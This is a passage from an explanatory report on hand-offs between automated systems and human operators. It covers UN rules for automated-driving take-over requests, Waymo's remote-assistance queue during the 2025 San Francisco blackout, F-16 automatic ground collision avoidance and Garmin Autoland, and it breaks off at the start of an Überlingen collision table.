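| 19 s | 524 m | Comes to a standstill (5.5.1) |

The rule about screens does nothing about a phone in the driver's hand, which is likely to cause a longer delay.

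In the minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car must stop wherever it can best reduce the risk. That may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in (2.28, 5.5.1). Manufacturers may set a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre (5.2.3.1). The driver can still take over while the car is stopping.

The ten-second rule does not apply to severe failures, when the car may begin stopping immediately (5.4.4.1.1). Severe failures include a loss of power, failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure (2.11.4), as well as rare faults in essential parts of the automation, such as a control unit (2.11.3). The failure of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe. The system must still try to hand over safely, but a driver taking over could have very little time to discover that the brakes are defective.

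### Checking that the driver can respond

A take-over request only works if the driver is awake and in the driver's seat. The car must issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt (6.1.2). It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the driver's controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a take-over request (6.1.3.1).

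If a driver faints at 130 km/h and the car uses all the time the rules allow, 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) could pass before the car starts to stop, and by then it would have travelled almost two kilometres. This delay is tolerable only because the car is still driving itself competently. A manufacturer can make the system react sooner, for example when the driver's eyes stay closed.

These checks can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver is aware of what is happening on the road, because someone absorbed in a film would also pass them.

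### What counts as taking over

The driver can switch the system off with the control that switched it on. That control must be protected against accidental presses, and the car must make sure the driver is steering (6.2.4). The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel (6.2.5.1). After a request, the driver only has to take hold of the wheel and be attentive (6.2.5.2). Being attentive means looking at the road or the mirrors, or moving the head in a way that shows attention to driving (6.3.1.1).

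If the driver presses the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a take-over request but keeps steering (6.3.2, 6.3.4). It may also weaken or ignore a driver input that would cause an imminent collision (6.3.6), and it may finish an emergency manoeuvre before letting the driver take over (6.2.5.3). These rules give some protection against a panicked swerve or pressing the wrong pedal, but they carry the same risk as the 737 MAX's software if a sensor is wrong.

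The rule has a weakness, because only a driver who does not respond gets the full ten seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel and looks up after two seconds can end the request and lose the other eight. The car checks the driver's hands and either eyes or head, but cannot check whether the driver has understood the situation. The driver's steering may also take much longer to settle, as it did in Merat's simulator study.

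When the driver takes over, Regulation 157 allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually and requires emergency braking and similar safety systems to stay on (6.2.6). But the car must not switch automatically to a lesser mode that continues to steer or control its speed. This should prevent one kind of mode confusion, in which the driver has taken over but thinks the car is still doing part of the driving.

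### Giving control back to the system

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car (6.2.2). The driver must switch it on deliberately, and it starts only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, the data recorder is working and the system has passed its own checks (6.2.3). A display must show when the system is active, partly through a signal the driver can notice without looking straight at it (6.4.2.2). If the system doesn't start when the driver tries to switch it on, the car must show that too (6.4.2.1). These signals should make a driver who presses the button and looks away less likely to wrongly assume that the car has taken over.

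After a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot use the system again until the car has been through a new start cycle (5.5.5).

### Emergencies belong to the system

Ten seconds is far too long to wait when a hazard appears suddenly. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, braking at 5 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of 36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres.

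| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 28 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 70 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 130 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead. It would reach the lorry in 6.9 seconds, before the ten seconds were over. To stop in time while decelerating at 5 metres per second squared, it has to start braking within 120 metres, or 3.3 seconds. The driver might take over by then, but the system must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates (5.2.4).

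If gentler braking than this would not prevent a collision, the situation counts as an emergency under the regulation (2.6), and the system must brake as hard as necessary or steer clear (5.3.2). With braking as hard as in the motorway example, the car would still need 109 metres to stop. The regulation does not require the system to prevent every crash, for instance when something appears at very short range. But unlike the autopilot on Air France 447, which switched itself off, the system must stay on in such cases (5.2.5.4).

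The system therefore deals with anything urgent, while the driver takes over in situations that the system can detect but not handle for long. The driver has to stay belted in and awake and respond to requests, but does not have to watch for hazards. If the driver has not taken over when the ten seconds run out, the car should stop safely, so the ten seconds are not a time budget in the sense used so far. This is close to what Bainbridge wanted for fast failures. It also suits the RPD model, since a driver who needs several seconds to recognise the situation, or never does, should still be safe.

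### The rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation with largely the same content. Both apply to automated driving in general, not only to lane keeping. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers among the vehicles that Regulation 185 covers. It also reports a Japanese co-chair's explanation that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road.

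Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement must decide whether to bring the regulation into national law.

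The new rules separate automated features that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares national and international rules, a fallback user must be inside the vehicle, so a remote operator cannot be one. Before the handover is complete, this person must be properly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control. Paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1 of Regulation 185 also requires the user to be looking at the area relevant to driving. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, defines this area as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, looking at one of these may be enough.

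A vehicle with no fallback user has to reach what the new rules call a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop, without help from anyone on board. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that automated driving features must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for, whether or not they have a fallback user.

In some respects the new text seems less specific about hand-offs than Regulation 157. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises:

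- Warnings would have to escalate if the user was not responding as expected.
- The vehicle would suspend its own entertainment when the handover began.
- If the user was not ready when the available time ran out, the system would have to cancel the handover and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition.
- The system would give up control gradually, and could take it back if the user was not driving safely.

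Regulation 157 already contains close equivalents of the first three. A proposal to state a rule explicitly does not prove that the existing text allows the opposite. For example, *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes an automatic move to a mitigated risk condition as already compulsory when a fallback user fails to respond. But countries involved in the work evidently thought manufacturers could misread the text.

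The fourth proposal addresses the driver who takes the wheel after two seconds but isn't ready. Regulation 157 gives such a driver little help apart from emergency systems. Under the proposal, the car would keep helping until the driver had it under control. The car would have to show clearly whether it or the driver was steering, or the proposal could create the mode confusion that Regulation 157 tries to prevent.

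The official guidance is also unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system approved under Regulation 157, in December 2021. Mercedes started selling it in Germany in May 2022, in the S-Class and the electric EQS, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It later raised the limit to 95 km/h, and offered a version in California and Nevada that worked up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Drivers could play a game or browse the web on the central screen. If they did not respond to a take-over request within ten seconds, the car stopped with its hazard lights on, placed an emergency call and unlocked its doors.

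Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class presented in January 2026. The newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the reasons were modest demand and high costs. The company turned its attention to a level 2 system, which works on many more roads.

Both reasons are commercial and neither concerns drivers who did not take over, so they do not prove that the hand-off had failed. Weak demand is unsurprising for an expensive option that worked only on motorways, in good conditions and mostly in slow traffic. The hand-off rules may have added to the cost, because a car that has to keep driving after a fault needs backup steering, brakes and power, while a level 2 car can rely more on the driver supervising it. Showing whether the ten-second model was safe would require records of how customers responded to real take-over requests.

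### Who is liable during the request?

Regulation 157 governs what manufacturers may sell and leaves liability to national law. But it requires a data recorder that shows the interactions between the system and the driver (2.15), which should help establish whether the system or the driver was in control at the moment of a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, makes a company responsible for how the car drives itself. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that the person in the driver's seat is protected from prosecution for the car's driving, with some exceptions, and that the insurer must compensate victims directly. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, wanted the protection from prosecution to continue during a take-over request until the person took over or the time ran out. Someone who ignored the request could therefore be responsible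 again even while the car was stopping itself.

Other countries divide responsibility differently. French law relieves the driver of certain responsibilities for what the system does, but the driver must take over when required. South Korean law requires the driver to respond promptly to a request to take over. In Germany the person behind the wheel remains the legal driver, and the vehicle's keeper is generally liable to victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

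American states disagree on who operates the car. Florida and Texas treat the automated system as the operator while it is on, although Texas generally sends traffic citations to the owner or a commercial permit holder. In California the operator is the person in the driver's seat, and in Nevada it is whoever switched the system on. Those are the two states where Mercedes offered Drive Pilot. *Road & Track* reported in 2022 that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility while the system was driving. Such a promise can settle who pays without changing whom a state may prosecute.

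The hardest case is a driver who takes over quickly but badly. A driver who grabs the wheel five seconds into a takeover request and swerves into another car was probably driving at the time of the crash, whereas the system would still have been driving if the driver had not taken over and the car had hit something a second later. Under rules like those the Law Commissions proposed, a driver could therefore have more legal protection by doing nothing for ten seconds than by trying to help. Courts could allow for how little time the driver had, but a law that said so would be clearer.

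### When the fallback is a stopped car

A minimal-risk manoeuvre reduces risk, but a car stopped on a motorway is still a hazard. The vehicles behind can stop easily in a slow queue, but on an open road a driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 163 metres to stop. A lorry or a bend may hide the stopped car until the driver is closer than that. Motorway drivers also expect the traffic ahead to be moving, and some will be supervising level 2 systems, like the drivers in Victor's test-track study who hit an object in plain view.

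Reports published in September 2026 describe two fatal crashes in the United States involving automated vehicles that had stopped. The reports redact the reasons for the stops, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vehicles were carrying out minimal-risk manoeuvres, had broken down or had stopped for something in the road. There may have been no takeover request, so the crashes are not evidence that a person failed to respond to one. They show why investigators need to know what triggered a stop and whether the vehicle could have reached a safer place.

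Stopping immediately is sensible if the brakes are failing, but if the only problem is that the system can no longer rely on its map, driving slowly for another few hundred metres might get the car to a hard shoulder. Regulation 157 largely leaves this judgement to the manufacturer, which must justify it to the approval authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials in October 2026 listed open questions for the new rules about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards.

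Under Regulation 157, a car that has stopped this way will not move off again without manual input (5.5.4). A driver who was only slow to respond can provide this within a few moments, but if the driver is unconscious, the car stays where it is until help arrives. A vehicle with no fallback user may have nobody on board who can drive it, so it depends on remote staff or a recovery crew to clear the lane.

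## The San Francisco blackout of 2025: many vehicles asking for help at once

A driverless taxi has no fallback user on board, so when its software has low confidence in a decision, it sends a request to a person in an operations centre. This works if requests are few and come at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, received so many requests from its taxis at once that its staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

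### Advice or remote driving

Remote staff can help a car in two ways. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software drives. In remote driving, the person operates the car over a data link.

Waymo relies on remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and requests a person's help to identify which lane is closed. That person sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what happened just before. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software checks the advice against the car's sensor data and can reject it.

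The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits for a reply, and it usually resolves the question before one arrives. If the software cannot determine that moving is safe, the car may stay where it is.

Early in 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora said its driverless lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers a request for help (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla said its staff may drive a stuck robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said its staff had used it only in training. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

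Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the companies make too much of this distinction. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. In RPD terms, a car that asks for advice keeps the controls but hands over part of the recognition, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

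### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds".

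Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. The same article cites Waymo's much lower staffing as proof that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary days, but whether 70 people are enough in an emergency depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help.

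### The afternoon of 20 December

At a dark traffic signal, American drivers are supposed to stop and take turns, as at a four-way stop. Waymo's cars can do this without help, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requested a person's confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted them to its much larger fleet.

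The times below come from two filings to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) submitted one. SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark | Waymo |
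| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and find a Waymo in the way | City |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 15:00 | Emergency dispatchers start phoning Waymo's hotline | City |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 17:28 | Staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | City |
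| 17:43 | Dispatchers phone about a Waymo blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold | City |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city gets more reports of stopped cars than at any other time | City |

There may have been enough assistants to handle the day's requests overall. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the work would have totaled 58 hours, which 70 people could do in under an hour. The real workload was different because the 7,000 excludes cars that got stuck, and the assistants also covered other cities. Even so, the timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than their total.

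### Where the accounts differ

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that ordinary congestion, rather than dark traffic signals, caused some of these stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 Waymos operated in the affected area that day.

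The city counted 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four.

Waymo also said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation doesn't disprove this, since neither filing explains why it was there.

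Accounts of the suspension also differ. In its filing, Waymo attributes it to street conditions, but Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the service should have stopped earlier. Waymo waited almost an hour after the surge began, which supports his view. Suspending the service stops new trips but does not help a car already waiting at a junction, which may be why so many reports came afterwards.

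Dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total three weeks later. It has not given the city the length or location of each stop, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical wait was.

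### How a queue can stop a fleet

In an invented example, a thousand cars each ask for help once an hour, and twelve operators take 30 seconds to handle each request. The twelve operators can handle 12 × 120 = 1,440 requests an hour, so they are busy about 70% of the time. If the requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of under two seconds for an operator.

Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. If no car ever had to wait, the fleet would send more than 9,000 requests an hour, over six times what the staff can handle. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows only until the moving cars generate exactly 1,440 an hour:

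- With 1,000 cars sharing 1,440 answers an hour, each car gets one every 1,000 / 1,440 = 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes.
- The car drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 36.
- At any moment 36 / 42, or about 86% of the fleet, is standing still.

Only about 144 cars are moving. If cars reach dark signals at random, half of the fleet has stopped within about five and a half minutes of the power cut, so a manager who waits for complaints from the street will act too late.

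The staff in this example work as fast as before, and every answer is correct. The original staffing is inadequate because it was based on cars getting into difficulty independently of each other, and a blackout gives them all the same difficulty at once.

Real streets can be worse, because a stopped car blocks others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Following that order is hard if the system treats each car separately.

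### Recognising a scene from a distance

The remote assistant also has to recognise the situation, with less to go on than people in the earlier cases. The fire officers in Klein's study started forming expectations on the way to the fire. A Waymo assistant takes the next request from a shared pool, usually deals with it in seconds and moves on to another car, which may be in another city. Each time, the assistant has to build situation awareness from nothing. The assistant can rewind the video to recover some of the missing context, but watching it takes time.

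The car's question can direct the assistant's attention to the relevant cue, such as the cones, but it can also lead the assistant to miss a problem the software didn't ask about. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car sends a proposed plan with its request, and the assistant can approve it or suggest another. This creates a risk of automation bias, especially when the queue is long and most proposals are fine.

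Markey's office worries about the delay in the data link. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. In its report, the senator's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a limit for remote assistance. A quarter of a second matters much less when the car is stationary and checks the advice before acting on it. In the blackout, cars waited minutes for an answer, so moving every assistant to California would have made little difference to the queue. The delay figures don't show whether someone in the Philippines recognises an odd American street scene as reliably as a local driver.

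An assistant who sees only one car at a time may also miss that the whole district has lost power, because one dark signal looks like a local fault. Someone has to watch the total number of requests to notice the wider outage.

### More staff, fewer requests or a better place to wait

In the invented example, doubling the staff would still leave 71% of the cars stopped. Halving how often the cars request help, or resolving two requests with each answer, would have the same effect. All three changes together would be enough to clear the queue.

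Relying on staff alone would be expensive. Keeping up with the requests would take at least 77 people instead of 12, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could keep trained people on call, but they would have to start work within minutes.

Waymo has mainly worked on reducing requests for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs to cross dark signals with fewer checks. Because one decision then replaces many separate answers, one mistake would affect many cars. A person can safely tell a whole fleet that the signals are dead, but each car still has to determine whether its own junction is clear.

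Waymo has also set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had improved staffing for major incidents and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. It would not say how many people it had added.

The remaining remedy is to make waiting safer. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. In the example, twelve people could handle about 156 cars without a queue, slightly more than the 144 that keep moving anyway. Parking the other 844 at the kerb would therefore have almost no effect on service and would clear the junctions. The cars would have to park before they got stuck and would need enough free kerb. A car could also proceed alone after a set time, if crossing carefully was less dangerous than blocking the road.

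The next big test came with the crowds on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that several ran out of battery and that tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them. Waymo said there were several causes and its cars had contributed to the congestion. Marking a blackout on a map would not have helped. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur.

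San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. Operators can easily meet that limit on an ordinary day, but they will need spare staff to meet it when the cars also need help.

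## Automatic ground collision avoidance: when the machine takes control and gives it back

A robotaxi requests human help when its software reaches a limit, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter can take control from the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds, pulls the aircraft up and gives control back.

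Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from a hard turn. These accidents cause 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) argued that accident rates would not fall much further until the aircraft could fly itself out of danger.

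### How the recovery works

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the sequence in slides from the NASA flight tests:

1. The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and direction.
2. It scans a stored terrain map around that path and keeps the highest point at each distance ahead.
3. It simulates its own recovery from the aircraft's current state: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb.
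4. It compares the simulated recovery with the terrain. While the recovery would clear the ground comfortably, the pilot keeps control. At almost the last moment when it would still work, the autopilot flies it.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, the autopilot disengages and the pilot has control again.

An example with invented numbers shows how late the machine can take control. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 250 metres a second, with its wings level. It loses 125 metres of height every second. In a pull-up at *n* g, it follows roughly a circular arc of radius v² / (g(n − 1)).

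- At 5 g, the radius is 250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,590 metres, and the aircraft loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 metres before it levels out.
- At 2 g, the radius is about 6,370 metres and the loss about 850 metres.

With a margin of 1.5 seconds, the 5 g recovery can start as late as 3.2 seconds before impact. The gentler recovery would have to start more than eight seconds before impact, when the pilot may still be diving on purpose.

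### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly low as part of their job, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Civil pilots often ignore or disable terrain warnings for the same reason, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA of how to certify such a system for light aircraft.

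The system therefore has to wait as long as it safely can. Waiting also removes most of the doubt about the pilot's intent, because a pilot who is diving on purpose will normally have pulled up by then.

The engineers measured the margin left when the machine acted as available reaction time, meaning how much longer the recovery could have waited before it was too late. They preferred time to height because 400 metres is plenty in level flight but may be too little in a steep dive. Test crews began with at least four seconds of margin and worked down through three and two to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

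LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but the pilot did not need it. An erroneous activation results from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map, and could fly a safe aircraft into danger. They suggest judging the overall benefit by a risk ratio:

**risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it**

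The ratio's numerator includes collisions that the system was never meant to prevent, failed rescues and collisions that the system causes. If there were 100 collisions without the system, and ten, two and one of these types respectively with it, the ratio would be 0.13. The ratio counts a collision caused by the system the same as a failed rescue, but LeClair and colleagues set a stricter limit on causing harm, in line with "do no harm". They would accept a failure to clear terrain once in 1,000 flight hours, but an error that creates a collision risk only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route.

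### Tests and rescues

The final F-16 flight tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing*. Crews re-created typical accidents and flew very low to try to provoke nuisance activations. On the last flight, a Lockheed engineer saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without any nuisance activations. This is encouraging, but the account comes from one of the designers and doesn't show how often nuisance activations occur in ordinary squadrons.

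The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS across its F-16s in 2014. On 5 May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it, and that August the pilot met the squadron that had tested the system, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, called it the fourth confirmed save. The case is particularly good evidence that the system prevented a crash, because there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot would have failed to pull up in time. When the pilot is conscious, someone has to judge whether they would have done so.

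The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by Auto GCAS since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The count does not establish that percentage because it leaves out the crashes that still happened.

### Why this hand-off works

Auto GCAS has to detect only one well-defined hazard, the ground, which is already mapped. The computer therefore has to predict only the aircraft's own path, whereas a Patriot battery had to work out what an object was and Uber's software had to predict where a pedestrian would go. The right action is also nearly always to roll level and pull up.

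The pilot does not have to recognise anything. In RPD terms, the software contains one type of situation and one typical action, which it simulates before using. A pilot would need several seconds to notice, understand and respond to a take-over request, and the example above leaves only 1.5 seconds to spare.

The system then returns control with the wings level and the aircraft climbing away from the ground, so a pilot who is still confused has time to look at the instruments. By contrast, MCAS on the 737 MAX repeatedly left the pilots with an aircraft further out of trim.

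Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot but has an override, according to Defence Blog, so a pilot who sees that a recovery is wrong can stop it. Disoriented pilots can also trigger a recovery themselves, without waiting for the last moment. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues want the pilot to be able to disconnect the system at once, but with the warning staying on while the terrain is a threat. A pilot who disconnects the system by mistake would then still know why it had acted.

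### Where it does not help

In 2023 an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in less than 30 seconds the aircraft began losing essential systems, including its navigation system and Auto GCAS, and that it crashed. The same fault disabled both the pilot's instruments and the automatic backup, so they were not independent safeguards. Auto GCAS needs good navigation data, and using bad data would break its first rule.

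A ground collision avoidance system must also let the aircraft land. LeClair and colleagues mention an interlock that stops such a system from acting when the landing gear is down, so the system will not prevent every crash on approach.

Low-altitude aerobatics leave very little room for recovery. In April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force display team, died in an F-16 after going from upside-down flight into a hard pull. The change in g-forces incapacitated him for about five seconds, and he began to recover about one second before impact, according to Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018). The crash was a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was fitted and active, but it shows how few extra seconds a pilot may need to recover.

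Less agile aircraft are harder to protect because they have to begin the recovery earlier. One solution is to simulate several escape routes, such as climbing turns to the left and right, and use whichever stays open longest. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested NASA software of this kind for a small Cessna. The software prevented a collision in about 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated cases. Many of the failures were at very low speed in very mountainous terrain.

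Hook and colleagues then replayed more than 8,000 real flights from around Van Nuys airport in California, and the software would have intervened unnecessarily on 34% of them. Most of these activations were near airports, often while pilots were practising landings. LeClair and colleagues had found few nuisance activations with an earlier system from the same NASA project, but they flew only 53 flights. Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the flight data, which caused a few false activations, but that is unlikely to explain unnecessary activations on a third of all flights. This version would fail the second requirement, however well it meets the third.

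### When the machine should keep control

The F-16's autopilot returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is no longer at risk of hitting the ground. LeClair and colleagues considered whether a light aircraft's autopilot should do the same.

| After clearing the terrain | Likely result | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep climbing in the current direction | The aircraft stays clear until the pilot is ready | Yes, as the default |
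| Switch off the autopilot, as on the F-16 | The pilot can carry on at once, but a confused pilot may soon need another rescue | Only for some low-level flying |
| Level off | The aircraft may head straight back towards the high ground | No |
| Finish the planned manoeuvre, such as a 180-degree turn | The aircraft may turn past the safe direction | No |

The F-16's rule suits a trained pilot who has a mission to continue. It also worked for the unconscious pilot in 2016, probably because blackouts from g-forces tend to be short and the aircraft was no longer diving. It would not suit a pilot incapacitated for longer, for example by a stroke.

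Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, deals with that case by keeping control until the aircraft has stopped on the runway. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. This is the closest an aircraft can come to a car's minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Garmin Autoland's first emergency use was on 20 December 2025, in a King Air twin-engine turboprop with two pilots and no passengers on board. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, according to the operator's account in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025). The system engaged by itself and landed the aircraft near Denver. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, according to *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (AIN, 2026).

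If that account is right, the pilots could have reversed the hand-off and chose not to. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation and said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The landing is good evidence that Autoland works in a real emergency, but it does not prove that the pilots needed Autoland to land safely.

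Their choice was still sensible. Lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing, so a pilot who feels fine after losing cabin pressure cannot reliably judge whether to take over. The King Air was also still in danger from cloud and ice, whereas an F-16 that has pulled up has escaped its hazard. A machine that can finish the job safely should keep control while the person may be unfit or the hazard continues, provided that a capable pilot can still override it. By August 2026 more than 2,000 aeroplanes had Autoland, according to AIN, so there should eventually be more than one case to learn from.

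### Überlingen: two sets of instructions

A takeover can also fail because people do not know whether the machine or another person has priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend but does not fly the aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the sequence of events.

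| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
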